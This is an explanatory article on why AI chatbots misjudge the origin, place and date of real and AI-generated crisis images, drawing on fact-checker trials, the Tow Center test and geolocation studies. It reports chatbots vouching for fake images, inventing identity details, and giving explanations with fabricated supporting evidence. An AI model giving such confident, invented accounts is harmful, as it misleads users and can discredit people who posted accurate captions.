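# How chatbots misjudge real and AI-generated images of crises

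## What verifying an image involves, and what a chatbot brings to it

In August 2025, people on the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, where a photograph of an emaciated girl in her mother's arms came from. Grok answered that it was taken in Yemen in October 2018. But the photographer Omar al-Qattaa had taken it for the news agency AFP in Gaza City on 2 August 2025, as Orsini and Mahieddine reported in *Grok, is that Gaza?* (2025).

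Grok, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot are among the chatbots that accept images or video as well as text and answer in text. Such chatbots are called multimodal assistants. In the summer of 2025, the companies behind them were not advertising them as fact-checkers, according to *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) in the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR). Many people still use them that way, particularly when pictures of a war or a flood spread before any newsroom has looked into them. On X, a user only has to tag Grok under a post and ask whether the post is true.

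Journalists had a method for this work long before chatbots. They call it verification, and it starts by taking the user's question apart.

### The questions inside "is this real?"

Someone who types those words under a photograph may want to know whether a camera recorded the scene or a generative AI model produced it. Or they may want to know whether the picture is years old, who made it, when, where, or why. A correct answer to one of these questions can leave all the others unanswered.

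*Image, Tell me your story!* (Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych, 2024) arranges most of them in a five-part scheme. The scheme comes from First Draft's *Verifying Online Information*, a guide for journalists by Shaydanay Urbani.

- Provenance: has anyone used the image before? Verifiers usually answer this with a reverse image search, which takes the image itself as the query and looks for copies or near copies in an index such as Google's. Urbani puts this check first, because an older copy of a supposedly new picture is an immediate warning.
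- Source: who captured or created it? The person who posted it may be someone else. In Urbani's example an eyewitness in Cairo films an event and sends the video to a friend in Paris, who posts it; the source is the eyewitness in Cairo.
- Date: when did the source capture it? The timestamp on a post gives only the time of upload. Working out the time of capture from the picture, for instance from the angle of the sun, the weather or the state of the buildings, is called chronolocation.
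- Location: where did the source capture it? Geolocation means matching what the image shows, such as a road layout, a hillside or a shop sign, to maps, satellite pictures or other images of the place.
- Motivation: why did the source make it? Usually to report an event, though the source may be a political activist with an agenda, or an artist whose harmless work someone else later passes off as news. Urbani considers this one nearly impossible to verify, since even asking the person may not produce the truth.

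Some of the answers may be in the image's metadata, which is data stored with the image. A digital camera typically records the time, the device and sometimes the coordinates in a block of metadata called EXIF data. Most social media platforms remove that block when a user uploads a picture, so a verifier generally needs the original file.

"Provenance" has a narrow meaning in this scheme. More often the word covers who made an image, when and where they made it, and where it first appeared. Even the narrow question can seldom be settled for certain. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, the United Nations human rights office's manual for investigators, uses "first copy found online" rather than "first copy online", because the original may have disappeared or may have passed through private messages before anyone published it.

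In an easy case, one search for an earlier copy of an image reveals its source, when and where it was taken, and why. A few days before the Yemen answer, Grok had wrongly said that another photograph from Gaza, of a girl begging for food, was taken near Sinjar mountain in Iraq on 10 August 2014. DW's *Fact check* (2025) ran a reverse image search on Google, which led to the Associated Press. The agency's records showed that Abdel Kareem Hana had taken the picture in Gaza City on 26 July 2025, as one of 11 showing people struggling to get food at a community kitchen.

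This seems to be typical. Tonglet and colleagues collected 1,676 images from articles by three fact-checking organisations in India, Kenya and South Sudan, and used OpenAI's GPT-4 to extract the answers to the five questions from each article. For 87% of the images, the fact-checkers had answered at least three of the five. About 86% of the articles mentioned reverse image search, and fewer than 2% mentioned geolocation. This suggests that checkers fall back on geolocation, which is slower, when searching fails, or that they use it without naming it.

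The scheme has a gap, though. None of its five questions asks outright whether a camera recorded the scene, and Tonglet and colleagues handle manipulated pictures in a separate step. For a synthetic image, meaning one made wholly or mainly by a generative model, "where did someone take this?" has no true answer, but a chatbot can supply one anyway. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport circulated on X. In the hundreds of Grok replies that researchers compared for DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), some placed the airport in Beirut, others in Gaza or Tehran. Gemini did something similar with a synthetic picture of a woman that AFP's fact-checking team in Uruguay showed it: it vouched for the picture and made up details of her identity, according to eNCA's *Hey chatbot, is this true?*

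An image can therefore be genuine in one respect and false in another. Tonglet and colleagues give the example of a photograph that people shared as an Indian plane evacuating passengers from Kabul in 2021. The photograph is authentic, but it shows an American plane in the Philippines in 2013. Verifiers call this an out-of-context image. A subtler example from the same collection is a picture that circulated as a scene from the civil war in northern Ethiopia. Checking only the country would not have revealed the error, because the picture does come from Ethiopia, but it shows a joint exercise of the American and Ethiopian armies that a local newspaper had posted about in August 2019.

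Conversely, a fake image can depict a real event. In March 2026, an arson attack in Golders Green, London, burned ambulances belonging to a Jewish charity, and an AI-generated image of the burning ambulances then circulated. Urbani advises verifiers to ask first whether the event took place. That is good advice, but in this case confirming the attack would have made the fake more believable.

### Four kinds of wrong answer

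The ambulance picture comes from a trial by Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity. From February 2026 its reporters drafted a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models shortly before publishing their own article. In five months they recorded 39 major errors. That is a count and not a rate, and a few of the errors concerned text rather than pictures, but the trial produced every kind of mistake an assistant can make about the origin of an image:

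| Error | What the image was | The assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic image given a wrong place or date | A traffic jam in Armenia | Gemini 2.5 Pro: the Burning Man festival in Nevada, September 2023 |
| Authentic image called synthetic | Footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates | Gemini 3.1 Pro: AI-generated |
| Synthetic image called authentic | An AI-generated picture of burning ambulances | Grok: a real scene from the Golders Green attack |
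| Out-of-context image confirmed | A 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia | Grok: a fire in Tel Aviv during Iran's missile attacks |

Giving an authentic image a wrong location and confirming an out-of-context image both place a real scene somewhere it did not happen, but they have opposite effects on the claim being checked. The people who posted al-Qattaa's photograph had captioned it correctly, and Grok's answer discredited them. Aymeric Caron, a French member of parliament, was accused of spreading disinformation for sharing it. With the Saudi fire, Grok's answer supported a false account.

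A chatbot's answer can also be partly right. Full Fact asked chatbots about a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station. Grok identified it as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT matched it to a residential fire on a named street in Tel Aviv on 26 October 2024, and one Gemini model also dated it to that month. Anyone who relied on ChatGPT would have rightly doubted that the video showed a new Iranian strike, but been wrong about the city, the date and the fire.

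The best evidence that chatbots mistake authentic images for synthetic ones is a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, which CJR published in August 2025. The researchers gave seven chatbots ten photographs by agency photojournalists, all of news events of a type that attracts misinformation. Every chatbot labelled at least one photograph as AI-generated, and one OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, mislabelled six. The researchers also asked for the location, date and photographer, and only 14 of 280 answers got all three right. The chatbots were best at identifying the location, followed by the date and then the photographer. Ten hand-picked photographs cannot yield a general error rate, and the models are more than a year old, but the results suggest that a correct location is weak evidence that the rest of an answer is correct.

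Some material fits none of the four categories neatly. ChatGPT mistook a video game clip of a fighter jet for footage of Israeli missile defences, and a scene from an Egyptian television series for footage of a real Israeli soldier. The television scene was filmed with a camera, but it doesn't show a real war.

### What a multimodal assistant is

A multimodal assistant typically has two main parts, an image encoder and a language model. The encoder cuts the picture into small squares and turns each one into a list of numbers. The language model takes in those numbers along with the words of the question and generates a reply one fragment at a time. Meta describes image use in its Muse Spark model the same way, with images and text as input and text as output.

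According to OpenAI, many of its models divide a picture into squares of 32 by 32 pixels, so a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 1,024 squares. Large pictures may be shrunk first. At the "high" detail setting, the company's current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, takes at most 2,500 squares, which reduces a photograph of 2,048 pixels a side to 1,600. Shrinking can make small lettering harder to read, and OpenAI recommends enlarging it. The company also warns that its models may read text in non-Latin alphabets less well. This matters for pictures of crises in much of the world, and other companies' models may have the same weakness. Grok's replies about the airport video cited the words "Gaza" and "Beirut Airport", when the only text on screen was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

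OpenAI states, both for developers and in its *ChatGPT image inputs FAQ*, that the model does not process file names or metadata. Even if a photograph's EXIF data records the exact time and coordinates at which it was taken, the model can use only the picture itself.

The language model's knowledge of the world comes from its training data, which stops at a date called the knowledge cutoff and so cannot include a photograph only days old, such as al-Qattaa's. Objections from users add nothing lasting to that knowledge. Grok eventually acknowledged its mistake about the photograph, but answered "Yemen" again the next day. Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in technological ethics whom Orsini and Mahieddine interviewed, explained that telling a chatbot it is wrong changes neither its training data nor the later tuning that shapes which answers it tends to give.

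Anything newer has to come from tools. The commonest is web search, where the model writes a query, a search engine returns pages, and the model reads their text before it answers. Most assistants search with words in this way and not with the image itself. Tonglet and colleagues put the general task into a formula:

A = argmax P(a | Q, I, E), with E = R(W)

Here the answer A is the most probable one given the question Q, the image I and the evidence E, which a retriever R fetches from the open web W. Without a retriever, the model has only the image and what it learned in training. In the paper's experiments, GPT-4 gave the exact date for 0.17% of the test images when it worked from the image alone. When it had no image, only the text of web pages that a reverse image search had found, it did so for 7.58%. Both figures are very low and GPT-4 is long out of date, but the gap suggests that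 accuracy depends heavily on the retriever.

Chatbots differ in what they retrieve and how they interpret it. When an altered photograph of Donald Trump's White House dinner for Xi Jinping circulated in September 2026, Grok repeatedly called it authentic, ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Copilot cited insufficient evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). Chatbots can also agree on a wrong answer, so agreement between two of them does not mean they are probably right. When AFP asked about al-Qattaa's photograph, Le Chat, an assistant from the French company Mistral AI that trains partly on AFP's articles, also answered Yemen.

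The same product can vary with the user's subscription and settings. Companies often reserve their stronger models, or higher usage limits, for paying customers, and many assistants have an optional mode that searches for longer. In the Tow Center's test, turning on such a mode produced more answers but not reliably more correct ones, while chatbots without it were more willing to decline or express doubt.

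Developers connect their software to the models through an application programming interface (API), where they choose the model and its tools. Full Fact ran its trial this way, and both OpenAI and Google objected that the results did not represent what ordinary users see. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them again. Its point about the models' age has some merit, since two of the three Gemini models belonged to an older generation. The retest is limited evidence, however, because it came after Full Fact had contacted the company, and several of the models in the trial had themselves corrected their answers once Full Fact's articles were online for them to cite.

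OpenAI's other complaint is harder to dismiss, because Full Fact's questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files, and a model that cannot open a link cannot examine the picture. This looks very much like what happened when Full Fact asked about an AI-generated image of a political rally in Wigan. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it as the back of a bus, and ChatGPT as a car boot sale.

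## Searching by description instead of matching the image

When someone uploads a photograph to a chatbot, the chatbot usually describes it in words and searches for those words. Google Lens, which fact-checkers use to search with an image, compares the photograph itself with other pictures. Many of the wrong answers chatbots give about where a picture comes from stem from this difference.

### How image matching works

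A reverse image search engine reduces each picture to a short series of numbers, known as a fingerprint. Comparing an uploaded picture pixel by pixel with billions of others would take too long, and it would miss most copies because websites crop, resize and compress the pictures they publish. Google's image search and TinEye derive their fingerprints from a picture's colours, shapes, textures and patterns, according to CJR.

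The commercial methods are more elaborate, but a simple public one, the difference hash, shows the principle:

1. Shrink the picture to nine pixels wide and eight pixels high, and drop the colour.
2. Compare each pixel with the one to its right. Write 1 if the left one is brighter and 0 if it isn't.
3. Each row gives eight digits, so the eight rows together give a fingerprint of 64 digits.
4. To compare two pictures, count the positions at which their fingerprints differ.

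Two unrelated pictures typically differ at about half of the 64 positions. A smaller or more compressed copy usually differs from the original at only a few, so a low count is good evidence of a match. This simple method can miss a copy that has been heavily cropped or mirrored, because it then compares different parts of the scene.

The engine computes the fingerprints in its index beforehand, so each search only has to find the ones closest to that of the user's picture. It can do this without identifying a flood or the country in the picture. If the index holds a copy, the engine returns the page where it appears, which on a news site often includes a caption and a credit.

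Google adds an "About this image" panel in some regions. According to Google's *Learn more about an image*, it may show when Google first found the picture or a similar one, which other pages use it, and which pages used it much earlier than the rest. The date is only the latest the photograph could have been taken, since Google may find it years later. A "similar" picture may also be a different one, so a checker still has to look at the match.

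Image matching finds nothing if the index holds no copy of the picture, which is usually the case when an eyewitness has just posted it. It also finds false captions as easily as true ones. If thousands of people have shared a picture as a scene from the wrong war, the search will bring up many of their posts, and the checker has to trace the picture back to its earliest use.

### What a description leaves out

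The assistants that the Tow Center tested in 2025 mostly searched by description instead of matching the image. They described the picture, turned parts of the description into search queries, read the results, and revised the queries until they had an answer.

A text search compares the query with the words on a page, which may have little to do with what the picture looks like. For example, Alberto Saiz photographed flooded streets in Valencia for the Associated Press (AP) on 30 October 2024. The caption describes people walking through flooded streets, then gives the city, the date and Saiz's name. An assistant that has only the picture can supply "people", "flooded" and "streets", but many other captions contain those words. The city, date and name would single out this photograph, but they are what the user is asking for. The assistant therefore has to guess the event before it can search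 for it properly.

A longer description doesn't help much, because captions rarely mention the details an assistant could add, such as the colour of a car or the writing on somebody's shirt.

The formula from Tonglet and colleagues can be adapted to show what gets lost. There, the evidence E came from a retriever R that searches the web W. In image matching the retriever also takes the image I as its query. In a search by description it takes only d(I), the assistant's description of the image:

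Image matching: E = R(W, I)

Search by description: E = R(W, d(I))

If two photographs get the same description, a search using that description will return the same pages for both, however different the photographs are.

Searching by description can confuse similar scenes, which is roughly what happened with Sergey Ponomarev's *New York Times* picture of a wrecked house in the village of Azgour, taken after the September 2023 earthquake in Morocco. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, running in its longer search mode, Deep Research, took it for a photograph from the early weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. CJR sets it beside a picture by Andrew Marienko of AP of a kitchen in Kharkiv after shelling. The phrase "photo of partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits both pictures.

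The captions may have made things worse. In CJR, the caption for the Ukrainian picture describes "a damaged kitchen" and the one for the Moroccan picture "a destroyed house". If captions elsewhere on the web were similar, a search for a kitchen would have favoured the Ukrainian picture, which was the wrong one. Image matching would have avoided this problem, because photos of two different rooms produce different fingerprints even when the same words describe both.

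A failed search by description is weak evidence that a picture is fake. The picture may be on dozens of news sites, described in words the assistant never searched for. Yet GPT-5 gave the lack of a match as a reason for calling a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza AI-generated.

### What the Tow Center measured

The Tow Center's investigation, which NewsMeter's *OSINT Pulse* (2025) credits to Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar, used ten photographs that had appeared in reputable publications. A fact-checker could have found the place, date and source of each reasonably quickly by following the links from a reverse image search. The test therefore strongly favoured image matching, and its results can't be applied to pictures that nobody has published before.

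The seven chatbots represented six products: ChatGPT, Perplexity (an AI search service), Grok, Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Copilot. ChatGPT counted twice because the researchers tested it first with o4-mini-high, then again with GPT-5 when OpenAI released that model in early August 2025.

Of the 280 answers, 14 (5%) were fully correct. GPT-5 did best, with just over a quarter of its answers fully correct.

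CJR reports 280 queries for seven chatbots and ten photographs, which is four per photograph for each chatbot, but it doesn't explain why there were four. They probably weren't separate questions about authenticity, place, date and source, because the researchers judged place, date and photographer together in a single answer. CJR says the tests varied in whether Deep Research or a similar mode was on, and in whether the chatbot received a downloaded copy of the photograph or a screenshot. Combining these options would give four queries, but CJR doesn't confirm that this was the method.

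GPT-5 appears to account for most of the successes behind the 5% average. If the seven chatbots received 40 queries each, "just over a quarter" means about 11 successes for GPT-5, which leaves about three for the other six together in 240 attempts.

The chatbots did best on location and worst on the photographer, as one would expect if they seldom found a copy of the picture. A viewer can often infer the location from the scene and, after recognising the event, look up when it happened. But nothing in an ordinary news photograph shows who took it. The photographer's name is in the credit, which appears on a page that carries the picture or in the agency's records. Asking for the photographer is therefore close to a test of whether the chatbot found the picture.

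GPT-5's results support the same conclusion. CJR attributes the model's better score partly to what looked like occasional reverse image searches, because it sometimes gave the addresses of pages that contained the photograph. It didn't do this consistently, and it was still frequently wrong. GPT-5 is also a newer and generally stronger model, and the test can't separate that effect from the effect of image matching, but finding the actual page probably helped.

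### One photograph, two answers

A search by description can succeed or fail, as Saiz's photograph of Valencia shows. A Google reverse image search found news articles that had republished the exact picture, many with a clear credit.

Perplexity, in its Pro Search mode, reached the same answer in more steps. It started with the number plate of a car in the pile-up. The plate had black characters on a white background and part of a blue European Union band, which Perplexity took as a sign that the car came from Spain. The stucco walls with stone or brick trim suggested southern Europe, and the muddy brown water matched other pictures of the Valencia disaster. Perplexity used these clues to refine its search terms until it had the event, the city and the date. It then searched for photographers who had covered the flood and named Saiz.

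The inference is impressive, but it depended on luck. White license plates with a blue band are common across the European Union, so the plate alone would not have narrowed down the location much. But the flood was a major news story, so there was plenty of coverage for a text search to find. Even then, a list of photographers who covered the flood would not be enough to identify who took this picture. Perplexity may have found a page that displayed it, or it may have picked the right name from several plausible ones; it is unclear from CJR's account which happened. This was the only one of the ten photographs in the test that Perplexity got right.

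Grok's Deep Research mode picked up many of the same clues. It also took the words "Venice Beach" on someone's shirt as a clue to the location and narrowed its search to Venice Beach in California or Venice in Italy. Since the plate and the buildings pointed to Europe, it settled on floods in Venice.

Each step looks reasonable if one accepts the step before it. The mistake lay in treating the shirt as evidence of the place at all. A clue helps to decide between two places only if it is more likely to turn up in one than in the other:

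P(shirt | Venice) / P(shirt | Valencia)

For a shirt with the name of a Californian beach on it, this ratio is probably close to 1, because people buy such shirts all over the world and an Italian is not obviously more likely to wear one than a Spaniard. A ratio of 1 should not change the balance between Venice and Valencia. The number plate is stronger evidence, because European plates are far more common in Europe than in California. A trained fact-checker makes this distinction without writing it down.

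Once an assistant puts "Venice" in a search query, the results will be mostly about Venice, however weak the clue that suggested it. Venice floods often, so there will be plenty of results. The assistant will find water, old buildings and people wading through the streets, all of which match the photograph, but it would have found much the same details for many other flooded European towns.

### How one wrong step spoils the rest

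The Tow Center's researchers observed that when a chatbot reached one wrong conclusion, its later steps often built on it. A chatbot that had the location wrong, for example, often got the date and photographer wrong too.

The reason is that a search by description works through the questions in a chain. The chance of a completely correct answer is

P(all three) = P(place) × P(date | place) × P(photographer | place and date)

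where each later factor is the chance of getting that step right once the earlier ones are right. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant gets the place right half the time, then the date half the time, then the photographer one time in five. It will get all three right in 5% of cases (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2). So a success rate of 5% does not mean that the assistant is wrong about the location 95% of the time.

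If an assistant gets the place wrong, the later steps are very unlikely to succeed. An assistant that misidentifies a photograph as Venice will search for the dates of Venetian floods and the names of people who photographed them. Saiz's name is unlikely to appear in the results, however long the search. This may partly explain why the longer search modes didn't reliably help.

Image matching can find a single page that gives the place, date and photographer, so it doesn't depend on a chain of guesses. A false caption can make all three wrong, but the user still has much more to check than with those guesses, because they can open the page and compare its caption with those on other copies.

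Descriptions are still useful, and sometimes they are the only thing to search with, for example when somebody has just posted a picture and no index holds a copy. One of the test photographs, which Salwan Georges took for the *Washington Post* at a protest in Los Angeles in June 2025, included out-of-focus signs. Most of the chatbots could read the signs, which helped them find the exact spot. Foeke Postma of the investigative group Bellingcat told CJR that he uses chatbots to interpret details he might not catch immediately. Mike Caulfield, who researches online information, regards a chatbot's reasoning as a first draft that is valuable if it offers a clue someone can verify. In the Valencia case, a fact-checker who had no match could have used the suggestion "Valencia, October 2024" to search the agencies' pictures of that flood.

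### Which assistants can match an image now

The Tow Center's scores are for models from the summer of 2025. OpenAI and xAI have both replaced theirs since, so the 5% success rate may not apply to the assistants people use today. Newer models may well be better at reading signs or at discounting a souvenir shirt, but much still depends on whether an assistant can search with the image itself instead of a description of it. This is only partly clear from the companies' documentation.

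Google has offered search by image for years, and its *Celebrating 25 years of visual search innovation* lists finding the original source of a picture among the uses. In April 2025, the company connected Lens to AI Mode, the part of Google Search in which a version of Gemini writes the answer. According to Google's *Bringing multimodal search to AI Mode*, Lens identifies the objects in the picture, and AI Mode then sends out several queries, some about the whole image and some about the objects in it. Google later extended this into "visual search fan-out", which *AI Mode can now help you search and explore visually* says is based on Lens and Image search combined with Gemini 2.5.

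AI Mode can draw on image matching, but that doesn't guarantee it will find another copy of a news photograph. Much of the system is designed to recognise things, and Google presents it alongside a catalogue of products in which it refreshes more than 2 billion listings every hour. Similar results are useful to someone who photographs a lamp to find others like it, but they can mislead someone checking a picture of a bombed street, who needs that exact picture. AI Mode is also a different product from the Gemini chatbot and the Gemini models that developers use, so its connection to Lens doesn't establish what those can do.

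OpenAI has been vaguer about how ChatGPT searches with images. Search Engine Land, a trade publication about search, reported that OpenAI had announced in its changelog for 13 June 2025 that ChatGPT could search the web based on an uploaded image. OpenAI encouraged people to do this when it announced GPT-5. But "based on" could mean that ChatGPT sends the image to a search engine, or that it looks at the image and sends words.

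OpenAI's later description of the process covers only text queries. *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a help page that was current in August 2026, describes how ChatGPT typically rewrites the user's request into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers. In its example, a researcher's question about cancer drugs becomes a short string of keywords, and ChatGPT may send a more specific string after reading the results. The Tow Center saw the same cycle of querying and refining with photographs. The help page doesn't rule out image matching, which GPT-5 did sometimes seem to do, but users can't tell from the page when it happens. Whatever method ChatGPT used, they can check whether it found a copy of the photograph by opening the links in its answer and looking for the same image.

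xAI publishes detailed documentation for developers using Grok, with examples that use Grok 4.7. Its *Tools Overview* lists web search, X search, code execution, image generation and a search of the developer's own collections as built-in tools. Reverse image search isn't among them, although developers could add it as a custom function.

xAI's *Web Search* describes two options that don't match images, though their names suggest they do. "Image search" lets Grok find pictures to put into its reply, for instance when a user asks to see a rocket on its launch pad. It searches with words, whereas a fact-checker needs to search with a picture. "Image understanding" lets Grok examine pictures it comes across while browsing.

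The second option could prevent some of the false matches that searching by description causes. Grok might search for a collapsed kitchen, open the page with the Kharkiv photograph, and detect that it shows a different room from the user's picture. But Grok could find the right match only if the description had already led it to the right page, and developers have to switch the option on. These instructions cover the version of Grok that developers build into their own software. The version that answers people on X may have different tools.

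Tests of image matching in these products are scarce. In August 2025 Indicator, a publication about digital deception, described more than 100 tests of Lens, AI Mode, Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral's assistant. The tests tried to identify people in videos, which is a different task from finding a copy of a photograph. Indicator's reporter found that Lens often returned the message "Results for people are limited" instead of an identification. AI Mode answered more often and was more likely to be wrong. It misidentified Jorge Ramos, a former presenter on the Spanish-language network Univision, as Anderson Cooper of CNN.

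Indicator also noted that Full Fact had found several cases where Google's AI tools repeated false claims about miscaptioned footage after Full Fact had debunked them. A tool can make this mistake even when it finds the right footage, if it relies on a page that describes the footage incorrectly.

No public test appears to have repeated the Tow Center's design with the models of 2026. Full Fact's trial that year included some newer models, but it used links to posts, so it can't show whether an assistant would have matched an uploaded image.

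## Inferring place and date, and why new events are taken for old ones

When a search turns up no copy of a photograph, an assistant has to work out the place and date from the scene itself. Assistants have become good at identifying the place, and can often narrow an outdoor photograph down to a region, sometimes to a street. They are much worse at exact dates, and when a new event looks like a famous old one, they may name the old one.

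### What the models read well

Human experts often work from the general to the particular. Radu Casapu, a Georgia Tech student, won the 2025 world championship of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess the location of Google Street View images. He starts with things that vary little within a country, such as roads and electricity poles, and then turns to vegetation and architecture. Georgia Tech (2026) describes how he located a picture of a road. A house with white walls and a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal. The trees looked like eucalyptus, which suggested northern Portugal or Galicia in Spain. He chose Galicia because the signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal.

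Multimodal models pick up the same kinds of clue, such as the number plate and the blurred signs in the Tow Center's photographs, and according to CJR they can compare such details with what they learned in training far faster than a person can. Researchers at Georgia Tech gave Casapu and two fellow students 500 Street View images each to locate, then gave the same images to GPT-5, Gemini, Llama and Qwen. The best model was right 90% of the time and the students 96%. But Street View images suit this kind of test because they nearly always show a road in daylight and any signs and poles beside it, whereas a news photograph of a hungry child may show little more than a face and a wall.

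Bellingcat has run a test with its own photographs three times. In June 2025 it gave 20 models 25 travel photos, with Google Lens as a control. A few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Lens and the rest did worse, according to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation*. The model that did best, o4-mini-high, also classified six of the Tow Center's ten press photographs as AI-generated, so skill at recognising places evidently doesn't carry over to judging whether a picture is authentic.

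Two months later Bellingcat tested 24 models on 20 of the photographs, leaving out five it had since published. Google's AI Mode performed best. GPT-5 was a step backwards. On a photograph of a city street with skyscrapers behind it, o4-mini-high had named the street, but GPT-5 in Thinking mode named the wrong country. *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, the Global Investigative Journalism Network's republication of Bellingcat's report, concluded that progress was not guaranteed.

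A year later, the models had improved. Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, gave each model 52 photographs that had never been posted online and asked for a single set of coordinates for each. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed more than half of the photographs within 25 kilometres of the correct location, and several models placed at least ten within one kilometre. No model came close to finding the exact location every time.

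Whether this is accurate enough depends on the purpose. GeoGuessr's scoring system, which many of these tests borrow, hardly distinguishes a guess 500 metres away from one 5 kilometres away. Bellingcat therefore added a logarithmic score, in which an improvement from 5 kilometres to 500 metres counts as much as one from 500 kilometres to 50. An error of a few hundred metres is too large for an investigator who wants to know which building a missile hit, but a guess within 25 kilometres is accurate enough to tell Gaza from Yemen. The mistakes about Gaza therefore need some explanation other than a general inability to read landscapes.

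A smaller test produced even better results. For *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), fact-checkers at the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper) took ten photographs from colleagues' phones, removed the coordinates and gave the pictures to six tools. Half of ChatGPT's answers were within about 0.39 kilometres of the correct location. The site compares this with a median error of 151 kilometres for players in GeoGuessr's top division. The comparison favours ChatGPT, which could search the web, while the players have to rely on what they know.

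The Paper's checkers also looked at how the tools reached their answers. For a photograph of the Chilean coast, Gemini identified lens-shaped clouds, which form where strong, moist winds cross mountains. ChatGPT identified a pier, then searched and found a 2023 Chilean government document that mentioned a pier and a waterfront promenade at Bahía Porvenir. Searching is quicker when a picture contains something man-made and distinctive. But The Paper warns that it can also find more support for a wrong first guess, as happened when Grok answered Venice.

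Before the test, the checkers ranked the photographs by difficulty. They considered a Los Angeles street with a clear bus stop sign and a landmark building the easiest, but Gemini placed it in Japan. All six tools located a scene in Spain, which the checkers had rated moderately difficult, to within a kilometre. The test was too small to rank the tools, as The Paper says, because it used only ten photographs and a single run. But Gemini's error suggests that users can't judge how far to trust a tool's answer by how easy the photograph looks to locate.

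### Recognising a place without working it out

An assistant's explanation of its answer may resemble Casapu's account of the Galician road, but the assistant may not have reached the answer that way. Experts who checked the models' explanations in the Georgia Tech study found many suspicious or invented details, though the invented ones often agreed with the correct answer. James Hays, who has worked on machine geolocation since 2008, thinks that a model recognises Italy, for example, from many features at once and then looks for supporting evidence, some of which is not in the picture.

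Hays inferred this from the explanations, so it remains a conjecture, but a result in *M4FC* (Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych, 2025) is consistent with it. M4FC is a collection of 4,982 images that 22 fact-checking organisations had examined. In one of its tasks, a model has to decide whether a photograph matches a candidate location. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the best of the five models, scored 81 out of 100 when given only the name of the place, 74 when given a map instead, and 68 when given a satellite picture.

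Someone who locates pictures by comparing road layouts and rooftops would much rather have the satellite picture than the name. The model's preference for the name suggests that it recognised places and was weaker at checking them against the ground. The task had only 72 test images, and the figures may be out of date because the model dates from 2024. The distinction still matters, because recognition works for places that a model has come across often but doesn't show when a new scene merely resembles one of them.

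### Why the date is harder

A photograph of a street can reveal where it was taken, because signs, kerbs and hills stay the same for years, but it contains very little evidence of the date. Shadows can indicate the time of day and the season, but the sun follows nearly the same path every year and reaches most noon heights on two dates in each. The weather can rule out some days once the place is known. Something tied to an event, such as a new crater or an election poster, can narrow the date to a week, but only for a viewer who knows when the event happened.

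In practice, then, the date usually has to come by way of the event. The method that Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych (2025), in *COVE*, devised for finding the true context of an image makes this explicit:

1. COVE runs a reverse image search and collects the captions it finds. It also looks for Wikipedia entries on people, products and landmarks in the picture, and has a model describe the picture in words.
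2. A language model, Llama 3, uses this material to fill in seven items: source, date, location, motivation, people, things and event. It may answer "Unknown".
3. If the date is unknown but the location is known, along with the people, the event or the motivation, Llama 3 writes up to three questions that might help. For a president in a foreign capital, it might ask when she visited.
4. The system looks for answers in Wikipedia, and Llama 3 tries again to give the date.

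On 624 images from real fact-checks, the last two steps raised COVE's score for dates from 3.3 to 7.0 out of 100, so more than half of that score came from reasoning from other information it already had. It scored 28.9 for location. On photographs from news organisations, it scored 41.5 for dates and 51.6 for locations. Tonglet and his co-authors attribute part of the gap to geography, since the news photographs came mostly from Western settings, which models tend to handle better, while the fact-checked images came mostly from East Africa and South Asia. Wikipedia also can't help with events that happened only hours earlier.

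M4FC found the same order. Its best model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 30.3 for dates and 45.0 for locations, although all the models could read web pages from a reverse image search. The two scores are hard to compare because both fall as the answer gets further from the truth, but the error is measured in years for dates and in thousands of kilometres for locations. Whether dates are harder therefore depends partly on whether being a year out is as bad as being 1,000 kilometres out.

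Counting only exact matches avoids this problem. *NewsRECON* (Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the date and place of *New York Times* photographs without reverse image search. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the exact location for 32.5% of them and the exact date for 3.2%. The researchers checked a random sample of 50 photographs by hand and found 15 wrong locations and 36 wrong dates.

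A more lenient measure in the same study, which gives partial credit for the right century, decade, year or month, reverses the order, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B scoring 59.3 for dates and 50.5 for locations. The model could therefore often date a picture roughly. A rough date is useful to a historian with an unlabelled print, but much less useful to someone who wants to know whether a photograph shows this week's airstrike or one from the year before.

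NewsRECON searches more than 85,000 news articles for ones that match a picture, then uses their dates and places to infer the picture's own. With the top three articles as evidence, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved to 35.5% on location and 4.8% on date. Finding an article about the right place is far easier than finding one that also matches the time. On a separate set of development images, the top article concerned the right place 28.6% of the time with the system's location ranking, but the right place and time only 2.1% of the time with its event ranking. The researchers also found that comparing a picture with the pictures in articles worked less well than using captions. They suspect that a shared detail such as a flag correctly identifies the country but doesn't show which event took place there.

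More evidence did not always help. In the sample of 50, the retrieved articles led Qwen2.5-VL-7B to correct five wrong locations but abandon six right ones. The articles helped more than they hurt over the whole test, but a model that relies on whatever it retrieves can abandon a correct answer.

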